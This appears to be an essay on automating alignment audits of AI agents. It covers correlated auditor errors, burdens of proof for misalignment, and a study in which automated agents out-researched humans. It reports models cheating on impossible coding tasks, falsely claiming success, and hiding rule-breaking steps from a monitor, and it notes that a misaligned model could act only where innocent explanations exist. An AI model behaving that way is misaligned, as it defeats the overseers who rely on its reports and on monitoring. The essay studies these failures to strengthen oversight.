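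Researchers can also try to create pairs of runs in which they already know what each agent intended. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls for an auditor that can distinguish an agent that takes a harmful action deliberately from one that takes the same action by mistake. In a rough trial, one agent was instructed to divert a payment to an address that differed from a friend's by a single letter. The other agent paid the friend back, and the researchers then changed that letter throughout its record. Both records then showed the same payment, but only the first agent had meant to misdirect it. That agent was following a prompt, however, so the problem of role-play applies here too.

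Better experiments may solve much of this. But Smith and colleagues allow that, in the worst case, a current model's beliefs and goals may be underdetermined. If so, an auditor would have no correct label to find.

### When auditors make the same mistakes

A second auditor doesn't necessarily catch what the first one missed. Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of problems. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 10 problems in every 1,000. If they fail on the same cases, both will miss 10%, or 100 in every 1,000, and the second auditor adds nothing. When each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ,

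share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If two auditors each miss 10% of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of problems, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Adding more auditors of the same kind may not help much. If no auditor built on a particular model can detect 5% of problems, a thousand of them will still miss that 5%.

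If every auditor misses a problem, it won't appear in any of their reports, so researchers can measure how much auditors' blind spots overlap only where they already know the answers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of that model, objects that the evaluators came largely from one model family and may have agreed because they shared assumptions. When a second METR analysis agent was asked to review a misleading account, it gave an even more lenient reading.

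*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) extends the argument from single findings to the overall judgement that a model is safe. In its example, AI agents write ten research papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption about how models work, a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if no paper contains an error.

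Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the model is scheming, and each paper alone would halve those odds. Ten independent papers would cut the odds to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%, but ten papers that amount to one piece of evidence would cut them only to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Evidence within a single audit can overlap in the same way. A stated reason, an automated judge's label and a model's summary of the transcript look like three pieces of evidence for a motive, but if the judge and the summary both relied on the stated reason, the label and the summary add little.

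Human researchers share biases too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Agents often share weights and training data, and training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice while leaving those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

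Pressure to produce an answer could add to the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. An auditor that has to name a motive also faces an impossible task when the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence to identify one, though the coding results may not carry over to auditing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated auditors' errors will overlap but don't measure how strongly, so that remains an open question.

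Readers who know that AI-generated research is unreliable can give it less weight. Thousands of papers might then persuade a careful reader no more than a handful of good ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort. This is a good argument when readers know roughly how unreliable the research is, but giving all of it less weight won't help them identify which papers share a flaw.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about the part of alignment research that consists of ordinary experiments, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated testing has corrected many scientific errors, but worry that a developer may learn that a safety assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous model. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by another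 member of the institute, likewise stresses that some tasks may offer no safe way to get feedback from outcomes.

Auditors can safely check much of their work on a single incident. An auditor who thinks the timeout caused the invoice agent's shortcut can test this in an isolated copy of the software. But there is no comparable test for a claim that the same agent would never sabotage its developer.

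### What people have to decide

Machines can suggest motives, including some that a person wouldn't think of. But auditors can only compare the motives on their list, and no calculation shows that the list is complete. A person has to decide when to stop adding to it, and should say in the report which motives the audit considered.

Whether an action was misaligned also depends on what the user or developer wanted. A model could predict that the invoicing team would object to a commit made without running the full test suite, but the team is the authority on what it wants, and it may not have a settled view. One engineer might have accepted the twelve tests for a two-line change while another insisted on the written rule, and more evidence about the agent wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

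How much evidence an auditor needs before accusing an agent of misalignment depends on what action will follow. Suppose that leaving a misaligned agent in service would cost a company 20 units, and that closer monitoring would prevent this loss at a cost of 1 unit. Monitoring is worth paying for once the probability of misalignment exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If the company's only other option were to withdraw the agent at a cost of 10 units, the threshold would be 50%. People have to choose the values that go into this calculation, including how much weight to give the harm of a false accusation, before a machine can work out the threshold.

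*If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that the burden of proof for misalignment will be high in practice. Observers have good reason to doubt claims of misalignment after many alarming cases turned out to be innocent, and sensational coverage has made real cases harder to believe. A capable misaligned model would also tend to act where its behavior had a plausible innocent explanation. If people demand near-certainty before taking even easy precautions, they could fail to respond to such a model at all.

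### The case for automating anyway

An all-human audit is still unrealistic for an incident as large as the one at Hugging Face. Human judgments also vary, as the disagreement over Lita's notes showed. A machine can at least apply the same rule to every transcript, but if the rule is wrong, it will make the same error every time.

The strongest evidence for delegating more comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, scored on public benchmarks. For seven of the ten, they also collected methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human one in all seven. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

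The comparison favoured the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the results. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, though the true rate could be higher. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

The agents also couldn't change how success was defined. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks could be used to test whether a fix worked. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Their example of a deception benchmark is MASK, whose labels Smith and colleagues question. A better MASK score shows that a model makes fewer false statements under pressure, which is useful, but not that it has become less inclined to deceive strategically.

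Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. In an audit, people would write the definitions, decide on the list of motives and label a blind sample. Machines would read every transcript and run the edits and reruns. People would then review each finding that could lead to an accusation. They would also review a random sample of the findings on which all the automated auditors agree, because any errors the auditors share would be among those findings.
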